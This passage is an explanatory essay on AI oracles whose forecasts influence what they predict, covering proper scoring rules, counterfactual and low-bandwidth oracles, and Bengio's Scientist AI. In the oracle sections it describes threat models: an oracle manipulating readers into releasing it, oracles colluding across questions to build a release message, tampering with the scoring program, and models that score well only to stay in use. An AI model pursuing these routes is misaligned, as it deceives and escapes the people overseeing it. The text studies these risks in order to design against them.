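where f′(q) is the slope of f, or how strongly the event responds to small changes in the forecast. The error vanishes only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report happens to be 50%. In the bed example the slope is −1, and the best report is about 46.7%, after which the chance is 43.3%. The oracle gains very little over the self-consistent 45%, since its expected score only improves from 0.2475 to 0.2467, but it does gain.

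In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove this much more generally. For any scoring rule that makes the truth the uniquely best report when forecasts have no influence, there is a reaction function with a single self-consistent answer where some other report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reaction functions vary, the best report is almost never self-consistent. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the self-consistent answers are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the AI would do best to announce that a run is certain. That would make a run 94.6% likely and give an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest 10%.

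They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. They drew 1,000 random linear reaction functions and computed the best report under the Brier score for each, dropping 52 runs that took too long. They measured the distance between the reported and true probabilities as the square root of the summed squared errors. It averaged 0.100 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. Real reactions may not resemble random linear functions, so these figures show only that the errors need not be negligible.

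For yes-or-no questions where f can't be too steep, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the rule has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They prove that every rule with such small errors has this defect, and that no proper rule can make the errors arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. The approach would therefore not work for a ministry that wanted separate probabilities for no shortage, a regional shortage and a national one. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, though only for yes-or-no questions and particular forms of influence.

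A more promising approach changes what the oracle optimises. The oracle takes the event's probability as fixed, finds the best report for that probability, works out how people would react to the report, and repeats the process with the new probability. If the process converges, the resulting answer is self-consistent. The oracle never compares one possible future with another, so the answer it reaches depends on its starting point. Bengio and colleagues' disinterested predictor is meant to achieve something similar through training.

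### How much forecasts move people

The slope of f determines how serious this problem is, and elections give some idea of how large that slope can be. In a study of the 1980 US presidential election, Skalaban found that Ronald Reagan's favourable standing in the polls helped win him more votes. The effect was modest, and it was strongest among voters whose earlier opinions were weakest. Skalaban controlled for a range of other political leanings, but voters may still have warmed to Reagan for the same reasons that put him ahead in the polls, and statistical controls can't fully rule that out.

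Experiments deal with this problem better. Besco (2016) ran a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans and found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls. Those who often discussed their vote with others were especially sensitive to the polls. But a survey measures what people say they will do. In a staged election from 1971, voters who saw poll results switched sides only after the experimenters added material designed to arouse their emotions.

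Forecasts could also affect turnout, if supporters of either side stay at home because they think the result is settled. The evidence on switching shows that polls can have little effect on how people vote, but a small change in votes can greatly change the probability of winning. Suppose an election is even, and the uncertainty about the final margin has a standard deviation of three percentage points. If a forecast persuades one voter in a hundred to switch to the candidate it favours, the margin moves by two points and that candidate's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 75%. In such a race, an oracle would have to account for its own influence when predicting the winner, even though it could almost ignore that influence when predicting vote shares.

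Polls are probably a mild case of a forecast changing what it predicts. Voters have their own reasons for preferring a candidate, but a health ministry may have little to go on besides the forecast, and the ministry can change the outcome by itself.

### Learning from the results of past answers

An oracle could learn how people react to its forecasts by making forecasts and observing what happens. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this kind of learning, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well in the conditions those models create. Most organisations already do a simple version of this when they retrain a model on recent data.

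Retraining doesn't always produce a stable forecast. In the bed example, if the oracle announces 70%, the shortage rate is 20%. After retraining, it announces 20%, the rate rises to 70%, and the forecasts continue to alternate. If the ministry reacts half as strongly, the forecasts go from 70% to 45%, 57.5% and about 51%, and converge on 53%. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the loss function, which measures the model's error, is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

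When retraining does settle on a model, Perdomo and colleagues call that model performatively stable, meaning that no other model would do better on the data it produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads also depends on the forecast. If the forecast chance of heads is ½ + θ, the actual chance is ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, but the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Stability is the better goal for an oracle because the optimal model lowers its error by exaggerating.

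But a stable answer can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the methods that look for stable points end up at the model with the highest error. Perdomo's later paper proves that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them. This holds even if their reactions have jumps, because the algorithm can choose at random among several forecasting rules. Yet perfectly calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. If every forecast fulfilled itself exactly, a forecaster who gave everything a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but tell nobody anything, even though forecasts of 5% and 95% would have come true just as well.

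Perdomo's guarantee also depends on observed cases. The error bound shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the bound takes four times as many cases. A bank with thousands of loans can collect that many, but a health ministry may see one serious epidemic in a decade. Its oracle would therefore have to predict the ministry's reaction from other evidence and work through the rounds of correction before it announced anything.

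### A range chosen by rule

Heitzig would let an oracle's answers influence events, since people ask in order to be influenced. He objects to having the oracle predict a world in which nobody reads its answer, because the founder who has just read it doesn't live in that world. When more than one answer would be self-consistent, he worries that a capable system might learn to use the choice between them for its own ends. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, and that a rule fixed in advance determine the set.

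The rule has to allow for what people do with a range. Someone who hears "10% to 40%" may decide that it means about 15% and act on that. So Heitzig extends the reaction function to sets. For any set C of probabilities, f(C) is the chance of the event if the oracle announces C. It includes the empty set, which stands for declining to answer. He then defines an operator that collects the reactions to every part of C:

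F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

A set C of probabilities is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. When the answer is such a set, the resulting probability is still in the set whichever part of it people adopt, and every probability in the set results from adopting some part of it.

There may be many such sets, and the oracle must report the smallest. A larger C has more parts, so adding to C never removes anything from F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that an operator with this property has a least fixed point, which is a set that the operator leaves unchanged and that lies inside every other set it leaves unchanged. The smallest set therefore always exists. If the question isn't performative, the least fixed point is a single number, the ordinary forecast.

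The calculation starts from the empty set. In the startup example, Heitzig assumes that the chance of success is 40% if the oracle declines to answer, so 40% goes into the set. Announcing 40% would make the chance 31%, so 31% goes in as well. Announcing 31% alone would give 23%, and announcing both numbers would give 27%, because he assumes that an ambiguous answer moves the chance back towards 40%. Repeating this on a grid, he gets every value from about 10% to 26%, plus some isolated points above that. The set leaves out 80% and 90% because the process starts below the precarious 80% and moves downwards.

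He also offers an even-handed variant that starts with the 40% and all three self-consistent numbers in the set. Its answer is the range from 10% to 90%.

Scattered points are awkward to report, so he also considers an oracle that may announce only intervals. His interval theorem has two main conditions. First, the reaction to a single number must be continuous and must never fall as the announced number rises. Second, the reaction to a range must stay within the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The answer then runs from the baseline, which is the chance when the oracle declines to answer, to the self-consistent number that someone would reach by starting there and asking repeatedly.

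The startup example breaks the second condition because announcing "98% to 100%" gives a chance of 94.1%, which is lower than the 94.5% from announcing 98% alone or the 95% from announcing 100%. Working through the intervals directly still gives the answer the theorem would suggest, 10% to 40%.

The bed forecast breaks the first condition, because the chance of a shortage falls as the forecast rises, and Heitzig's rule works badly there. If the oracle declines to answer, the ministry hires nobody and the chance of a shortage is 70%. Announcing 70% lowers it to 20%, so the interval has to contain both numbers, and the answer is "20% to 70%". Yet 45% is the only self-consistent answer, so the oracle had no choice between answers for the rule to remove. It would be more sensible to report the single number when only one is self-consistent and to use Heitzig's rule when there are several.

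Even then, if the founder would leave her job for a 30% chance of success but not for less, an answer of 10% to 40% doesn't help her decide, and an answer of 10% to 90% would help hardly anyone. The narrower answer also leaves out that her company would probably succeed if people believed it would, which she would badly want to know.

She could ask the oracle for the reaction function, meaning her chance of success if investors heard a forecast of 10%, 50% or 90%. People would then choose the future, much as they do with a list of policy options. But her choice would be hard to keep private. Investors who learned that she had picked the 90% forecast to encourage them might not believe it, and then it would no longer come true.

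Heitzig's paper is a single-author preprint, written with the help of an AI assistant, and its reaction functions are invented. He leaves open how an oracle should estimate reactions to answers it never gives, since we can observe what happens only after the answer it announces. Decision markets have the same difficulty with options that nobody chooses. The problem is worse here because the calculation depends on the reaction to every part of the set, including many announcements that no oracle would make.

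## Designs that limit what an answer can be aimed at

If an oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read its answer, it can raise the reward by changing what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two remedies. Their counterfactual oracle gets no reward from the effects of its answers, and their low-bandwidth oracle has very few answers to choose from.

These designs are meant for a worst-case oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it maximises its reward, and at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest reward. Such an oracle would give that output whatever it was asked. A design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe with weaker systems.

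### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

If the operators switched the oracle off and threw its answer away, it would have no incentive to manipulate anyone, but also none to answer correctly. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by randomly selecting some answers to hide from readers and scoring the oracle only on those.

1. The ministry asks its question and the oracle writes an answer, which nobody reads yet.
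2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small, say 1%.
3. If the device spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do they read what it wrote.
4. If the device erases the answer, no human ever sees it. A program keeps a hidden copy, waits for the event, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came.

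Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule, with higher scores better here. The reward is S(F, o) after an erasure and zero otherwise, so

expected reward = P(erasure) × (expected S(F, o), given erasure).

The oracle can't affect the first factor, because the device is random. In the second factor, F doesn't depend on o, because nobody has read o, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given erasure or, for a yes-or-no question, the probability of the event if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle would gain nothing by persuading a reader to release it, because it has already finished with a reward of zero by the time anyone reads its answer.

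Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was erased unread, the company made a fixed profit. When people read it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero on the erased predictions but not on the others. For a company whose fixed profit was 6, it learned to predict 6, and the company made 7.8 when people read the prediction. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true after being read. The experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't test the safety claim, because this network could not have manipulated anyone.

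### The epidemic with a 1% chance of erasure

In the bed example, the chance of a shortage is 70% if the ministry gets no forecast and hires nobody. Suppose that after an erasure the oracle's reward is one minus its Brier score.

| Announced chance | Expected reward | Chance of a shortage once the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0054 | 70% |
| 45% | 0.0073 | 45% |
| 70% | 0.0079 | 20% |

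Suppose the oracle forecasts a 70% chance of a shortage, the ministry hires every nurse it can find, and the chance falls to 20%. The 70% was the chance of a shortage without the forecast. The minister can't use it to judge whether the beds will last once she has hired the nurses. Only the erased forecasts give a fair test of the oracle's accuracy, and there are few of them. If a ministry asked one question a week, about one answer every two years would be erased and could be scored.

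Erasures also make shortages more likely. In one case in a hundred the ministry hires nobody, so the average chance of a shortage is 20.5% instead of 20%. That increase is small overall, but the risk is much higher for patients during an epidemic in which the answer is erased.

The forecast also depends on what the ministry does when it gets no answer. If a blank screen makes officials nervous enough to hire half the available nurses, the chance of a shortage when no one reads the answer might be 45%, and the oracle would report that figure. A minister who took it to be the risk of doing nothing would underestimate that risk. The ministry has to decide in advance how it will respond to an erasure, and interpret every answer as a forecast that assumes that response.

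The ministry can also use that commitment to ask about policies. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can give a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. The ministry could promise to draw one of its four school policies by lot whenever the device erases the answer. The oracle would forecast the result of each policy, and the program would score the forecast for the one drawn. The ministry would learn what each policy is likely to cause while leaving the choice to chance in only 1% of cases, but each policy would be tested only once in 400 questions on average. The ministry would also have to keep its promise in the middle of an epidemic. If the oracle expected officials to override the lot whenever it picked an unpopular policy, its forecasts would reflect that.

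### Choosing from a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a list that people have already judged safe. A choice among N answers conveys at most log₂ N bits, so a yes or no conveys at most one bit and a choice among 1,024 answers at most ten. A page of 3,000 characters from a 32-symbol alphabet can carry 15,000 bits, which is more than enough for a persuasive argument.

Short lists also limit the harm from a bad choice. Suppose an answer picked at random from the list has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to some disaster. The risks of all N answers then add up to N in 10,000, and no single answer can be riskier than that total. The worst answer on a list of four therefore carries a risk of at most four in 10,000, while a list of 10,000 could include an answer that makes the disaster certain.

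People always read this oracle's answer, and its reward depends on what happens next, so it does have an incentive to influence events. If the ministry asks which region will have the worst bed shortage and sends its reserve nurses there, that region may no longer have the worst shortage. The oracle would get a higher reward by naming a region whose shortage the extra nurses can't fix. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer with the highest expected reward is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

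Some answers can be scored only by comparison. If the ministry can afford to test two drugs, it could ask the oracle which of eight candidates is best, test that one and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. But if a panel of experts judges the drugs, the oracle is rewarded for whatever impresses the panel, and a drug that looks good in a short trial may not be good.

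### One question at a time

Both designs treat each question as a separate episode. The oracle's reward for a question must be final by the end of that episode, so nothing that happens in later episodes can affect it.

Without this rule, the counterfactual oracle would again have a reason to influence people. It gets no direct reward for an answer that the ministry reads, but that answer could make a later question easier. For example, the oracle could frighten the ministry into a long lockdown, which would make next month's hospital admissions very easy to predict. It would then get a high reward if the device erased next month's answer.

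A low-bandwidth oracle that collected rewards over many questions could build a dangerous message out of answers that are each harmless. Separate oracles could do the same together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. If they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, each could supply half of a message that gets them both released. The operators can avoid this if they can check the first half and settle its reward before asking for the second.

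Officials using the counterfactual design must also not put the same question to another oracle after an erasure, and they would find this rule hard to keep. If they broke it, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to break the rule by rephrasing their questions or splitting them up, because they will want to know the answers. The training data would then come from a world that the oracle's predictions had influenced after all.

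### Diagrams of the incentives

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) analyse the counterfactual oracle in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. Their diagrams have nodes for the system's decision, its reward and relevant facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that, once information useless for the decision is deleted from the diagram, a system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a path of arrows leads from that part to the reward.

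In a causal influence diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, arrows lead from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the system has both an incentive and the ability to influence the world. A counterfactual oracle never has both at once. When people read its answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to the reward and the incentive disappears. When the answer is erased before anyone reads it, the reward depends on the world, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) combines the two cases in one diagram, which shows the real world beside an imagined one where nobody reads the answer, with an arrow to the reward only from the imagined world.

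These proofs depend on the diagram having the right arrows. If an official reads an erased answer, or the oracle can tamper with the program that scores it, the diagram is missing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap and mention a Super Mario game in which players can run arbitrary code by pressing the right buttons in the right order.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasure into the oracle's own calculations. The oracle learns a model of the real world, then makes one change to the model so that people in it always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the altered model and displays that answer in the real world, so the ministry never has to go without a forecast.

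The drawback is that the oracle must predict the effects of a blank screen without having observed one. Holtman notes that the random erasures in the original design supply this experience. As a substitute, he suggests learning from times when people asked about something else and so received no information about the present question. But a ministry asks about beds when it is worried about them, so the weeks in which it asked about flu vaccine instead were probably calmer. An oracle that learned from those weeks might underestimate the danger when officials are worried. Random erasures avoid this bias because they are equally likely in calm weeks and bad ones.

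### What people would ask

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) invited LessWrong readers to find safe and useful questions for either design. Entrants had to say how long each episode would last and how the oracle would earn its reward within that time. Many entries did not meet this requirement. One list of questions included "Can we trust you?", which nobody could score within an episode.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* announced the winners a year later. Armstrong found that a counterfactual oracle was best used to speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have produced themselves. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, won $350 for ideas of this kind. One was to have the oracle predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. After an erasure, a program would compare the predicted posts with the real ones. Dai also proposed predicting newspapers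 and scientific journals, to get early warning of disasters and early access to discoveries.

The best low-bandwidth questions asked the oracle where people should look. Dai shared this prize with William_S, who suggested listing possible lines of criticism of a plan for building safe AI. The oracle would choose one, its users would choose another at random, and they would spend equal time thinking about each. The oracle would earn its reward if its choice proved more useful. Dai's winning entry had the oracle name a place to search for evidence of a serious crime, which he said could support "a minimally intrusive police state". The contest's safety rules covered manipulation by the oracle but did not prevent a government from using it this way.

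Dai also noticed that a counterfactual oracle underestimates the risk of the worst disasters, because it gets no reward when a disaster destroys the program that scores it. Suppose that in 10% of epidemics where the oracle's answer goes unread, the hospitals collapse and the bed register stops working, and that beds run short in another 60%. The true chance of a shortage is 70%, but the program can score only the 90% of epidemics in which the register still works. Shortages occur in two-thirds of those, so the oracle would answer 67%. If the ministry asked whether the register would fail, the oracle would answer 0%.

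Another entrant proposed rewarding the oracle immediately, as if the disaster had happened, and correcting the reward later if the program survived. Dai replied that this wouldn't help an oracle built by machine learning, since it would still be trained only on cases where the program survived. He thought the oracle could still predict failed attacks on itself, which would be a useful warning as long as people remembered that the attack might succeed.

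### Whether the unread world is the right one

Heitzig's objection, that the premise "nobody reads this" is false for anyone who has read the answer, holds for the founder and her startup. A counterfactual oracle would give her 40%, her chance without a forecast, but once her investors read that, her chance is 31%. If she would leave her job only for a chance above 35%, the answer would lead her to leave when she shouldn't. But a minister deciding whether to hire nurses needs to know what will happen if she doesn't, and a forecast for the world where nobody reads the answer gives her that, as long as officials would do nothing after an erasure. The objection shows that the counterfactual oracle answers a narrower question than people usually want to ask, but not that its answer is false, since the erasure was a real possibility when the oracle wrote it.

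*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, proposes telling the system to assume that its output has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. Actually erasing some answers, however rarely, prevents this problem. The paper also suggests having a second copy of the system judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm. This would supply some of the information that the counterfactual answer leaves out, though people would react to the second copy's judgment too.

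Rubi and Johannes suggest having the oracle predict a world closer to the real one, in which people read forecasts from a simple program that always gives the same probabilities. If that program always gave 30%, the ministry would do most of its hiring only when the real oracle gave its forecast, and the oracle would give 60%. The forecast still doesn't describe what happens after the ministry reads "60%", but the imagined ministry at least has a forecast to act on.

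### What else might be in the unread world

An accurate prediction of the unread world reproduces whatever is in it. A contributor called cousin_it suggested asking the oracle for a message from the future. After an erasure, people would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, and the oracle would try to predict that message. The same contributor then found a serious flaw. If a hostile AI took control during that week, it would write the message, and an honest oracle would deliver it to people in the present. If people used many oracles with overlapping periods, the message could pass from one oracle to the next and reach the present from decades ahead. Armstrong awarded $150 for this discovery.

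In the *Contest* thread, Dai replied that the hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain power in another, which it might not choose to do. Someone else's suggestion led to a partial remedy, in which people who erase an answer about the next N days would stop using oracles for N days and compensate their clients from an insurance fund. That breaks the chain of messages but doesn't protect against an AI that arises within a single period. The risk is much greater for long texts than for numbers. A forecast of bed demand gives a hostile author very little room for a message, so it makes sense to combine the two designs by letting a counterfactual oracle answer only with a number or a choice from a list.

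Other oracles in the unread world cause a subtler problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world where nobody sees its own forecast but people still see the other's. In the epidemic example, a ministry with two such oracles could erase one forecast and still read the other, and the two forecasts could match only at the self-consistent 45%. Where several answers are self-consistent, the problem of choosing among them returns. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the oracle would have to predict a world in which nobody can build an oracle, and they don't know how to train it to do that. A ministry that follows Armstrong and O'Rourke's rules still can't stop other people from consulting their own oracles.

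### Whether training produces the intended motive

The proofs show which answers earn the most reward, but not that training will produce a system that cares only about that reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection in the contest thread. He didn't accept that if manipulating people wouldn't increase a model's reward, the model won't do it. He wanted an argument about which models a given training method would find.

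Two models could earn identical scores by predicting 70% in every erased case. One might simply be predicting the world in which its answer goes unread, while the other might predict accurately because good scores keep it in use until it can pursue something else. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued in the same thread that most systems that learn to pursue goals would have goals extending beyond the erased cases. He added that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, doesn't distinguish a system whose goals concern one episode from one whose goals concern many. Rubi and Johannes compare the problem to asking someone whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows the fight is imaginary but may still choose an answer that will impress their friends.

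Armstrong told entrants that they could assume this problem was solved or unsolved, whichever suited their proposals. Christiano doubted that erasures were necessary. In ordinary training, engineers collect data first and then look for the model that predicts it best, so a candidate model's own answers have not affected the data used to judge it. He accepted that repeated training of this kind would settle on self-consistent answers but saw no reason to think that harmful. On this view, the important question is whether anything in training favours answers because of their effects. Bengio and colleagues try to design a training process in which nothing does.

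## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

Confinement limits what a system can do to pursue its goals but leaves the goals themselves unchanged. The counterfactual oracle also maximises its reward, but it earns none by influencing people. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme tries to prevent the goals from forming. If training never gives a predictor a preference between full hospitals and empty ones, it has no reason to bias its forecasts towards either, whether or not it is confined.

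The programme began in February 2025 with *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which made its case without equations. It proposed a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Such a system could help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, or help researchers build more capable AI safely. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues replaced much of this description with formal definitions and a theorem. They also changed how the system handles the effects of its own answers. The 2025 version could predict a world in which it didn't exist, while the 2026 version predicts what would happen if people heard a particular answer, so the forecast applies to the person reading it.

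### Separating claims from facts

Developers train a language model first to predict human text and then, usually, to produce answers that people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues think either step can give the model goals that nobody chose. People write to persuade, please and get what they want, so a model that imitates them may pick up those aims. Training on ratings rewards the model for an answer's effect on the reader.

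The team would deal with imitation by rewriting the training data, a step they call contextualisation. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) called it "truthification" because every resulting record is meant to be true. A program enters direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results as facts. It enters everything else as a communication act, which records that a named source made a claim at a particular time and place, so the record can be true even if the claim is false.

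Suppose people disagree about whether children spread the new virus as readily as adults do. After the rewriting, the data might include these records:

- The teachers' union stated on 3 March: "Children spread the virus as readily as adults."
- The paediatricians' association stated on 5 March: "Children rarely spread the virus."
- Of 50 adults living with a child who fell ill first, 20 tested positive within ten days.

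Only the test results count as fact. If the researchers who ran the tests published a conclusion, that would be another communication act, because Bengio treats claims in scientific papers the same way as tweets. Whether children spread the virus is a latent variable, which nobody has observed directly and the predictor has to infer.

One advantage of training on the rewritten text is that repeating a claim no longer makes it seem more likely to be true. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim, while one trained on the rewritten text would only learn more about the people who believe it.

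It won't always be obvious which records should count as facts. Hospitals might fill in the national bed register by hand, and a hospital that wants more money has a reason to report fewer free beds. If the program enters "12 beds free" as a measurement, the predictor has to treat the number as true, but if it enters "the hospital reported 12 beds free", the predictor can account for the hospital's motives. Bengio and colleagues want doubtful records entered this second way, as communication acts, which is the safer way to err. But they specify only what the program must achieve, and everything the predictor learns depends on how well someone builds that program.

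### From the evidence to a probability

The target for the predictor is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give a statement after taking all the data into account:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is any context that comes with the question, and D_n is the dataset of n records. The prior P_0, the probabilities the reasoner starts with, favours simpler accounts of how the world works.

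Suppose the prior gives an even chance that children spread the virus as readily as adults, and that the likelihood of each record is as follows.

| Record | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The union says children spread the virus | 90% | 80% |
| The paediatricians say they rarely do | 30% | 60% |
| The household tests come out as they did | 60% | 20% |

If the records are otherwise independent, multiplying down the columns gives 0.162 and 0.096. The posterior is 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.096), or about 63%. Without the union's statement, it would be 60%. The statement makes little difference because the union would probably have made it either way. Adding 500 newspapers that copied the statement would not change the posterior if they would have copied it regardless.

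Nobody can compute the posterior for every sentence in a language, so a neural network, Q, approximates it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when Q agrees with P_n on every question. With more computing power, Q should therefore get closer to P_n and become safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts this with current systems, which it says tend to become more deceptive when trained with more computing power. But computing power can't improve the evidence, so if the household tests happened to be misleading, a perfect predictor would still output 63%.

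A second trained model, the explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might bear on a question. When a source has claimed something, the explainer must include the claim itself among these statements. For the union's record, it has to propose "children spread the virus as readily as adults", and the predictor has to estimate how likely that is, regardless of who said it. So the predictor is trained to judge facts even in fields where nearly all the data are things people said.

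The explainer also helps the predictor answer questions. If the minister asks whether beds will run short with the schools open, the predictor can answer directly or reason through the disputed claim. Suppose it puts the chance of a shortage at 80% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Reasoning through the claim then gives 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.4, or about 65%. A perfectly coherent predictor would give the same answer by either route, whichever intermediate statements the explainer had proposed. If its direct answer were 50%, some of its probabilities would have to be wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues can therefore tolerate an explainer that sometimes makes misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the predictor judges them neutrally.

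All this assumes that the predictor interprets "children spread the virus" the same way the minister does. A network might instead learn to treat the sentence as shorthand for "reputable sources accept that children spread the virus", which would explain much of the text just as well. Bengio and colleagues reply that the sentence also has to help explain test results, denials and translations, and that the plain meaning does this more simply. Asked at his talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning and said he couldn't completely rule it out. Researchers could test for it by asking paired questions, such as whether children spread the virus and whether the health ministry says they do. The test would be most informative on topics where officials turned out to be wrong.

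Bengio claims that people could believe the predictor when it is nearly certain of something, though not that it would reveal everything it could work out. Most forecasts are uncertain, so he would apply this to statements about the probability itself, such as "The posterior chance of a shortage is between 60% and 70%", which is either true or false given the data. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of ever more data and computing power, so the minister can't use it to judge how far off today's forecast might be.

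### Deciding whether to release the answer

Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, determines what people see. It looks for a self-consistent answer by asking the predictor how likely the event would be if the answer were 10%, 20% and so on. For the bed forecast, it would choose 45%. If several answers are self-consistent, as they were for the startup, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose by an explicit rule, such as the lowest predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the least committal answer about the future, which is closer to Heitzig's ranges. Somebody still has to pick the rule, but an auditor can read it, whereas a preference encoded in a network's weights is much harder to find. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that getting accurate answers to these what-if questions remains an open problem.

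Announcing a 63% chance that children spread the virus won't change whether they do, so the scaffold can skip that step for the disputed claim. The announcement could still do harm, for example by frightening parents away from clinics and leading to a measles outbreak, which the designers might have listed among the harms to avoid.

The scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of the outbreak twice, once assuming the scaffold releases the answer and once assuming it gives none. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α. Suppose α is 0.5 and the chance of an outbreak is 2% without the answer. If the answer would raise that chance to 3%, the log-odds would rise by 0.42, so the minister gets her 63%. If the answer would raise it to 5%, the log-odds would rise by 0.95, so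 she sees only "noprediction".

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a clearer example. A user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to serious harm, so the scaffold withholds the first estimate.

Using log-odds makes the rule strict about remote harms and lenient about likely ones. With the same threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but release one that raised a risk from 50% to 60%. During an epidemic that is already going badly, releasing such an answer could lead to many deaths.

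The rule also treats silence as the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. An epidemic is often such a situation. If the scaffold withheld a bed forecast because of the risk of measles, the ministry might not hire the nurses it needed. The rule would account for that only if the designers had also listed bed shortages as a harm.

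### What consequence-invariant training excludes

The same predictor answers the question and estimates how much harm the answer could do. If it had a stake in the outcome, it could get a dangerous answer released by understating the danger, so the safety of the release step depends on training the predictor to have no such stake.

Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer predicting the result of a match he is playing in. He can make sure he is right by predicting that his team will lose and then throwing the match.

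The requirement excludes several common methods:

- reinforcement learning that rewards a system for what its outputs bring about in the world
- training on human ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the people rating them
- updating a predictor on the errors of forecasts that people have already read
- comparing saved versions of a predictor after release and keeping the most accurate
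- training a predictor to reduce its expected future errors, since it could do so by changing the future.

Developers can still train the predictor on a fixed collection of past records. It can learn from them how people react to forecasts, just as it learns how they react to vaccines. The results of its own forecasts can also go into the data for a later predictor, which allows slower feedback. If developers dropped every design whose published forecasts had scored badly and kept the rest, they would be selecting predictors by hand for the effects of their forecasts.

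The requirement can also be stated mathematically. If two futures share the same past and the prior treats them as equally likely, consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor the same as its counterpart with those futures swapped. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for "up" becomes the actual probability. A predictor could drive the number to +10 by giving "up" a 75% chance whenever the number was below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was above. Its mirror image would drive the number to −10, and the training must not favor either predictor.

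The requirement gives no protection against a predictor that drove the number to zero, because that predictor would be its own mirror image. Few of the futures people care about have a clear mirror image. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries the predictor's questions can express, but they don't analyse how many that is.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

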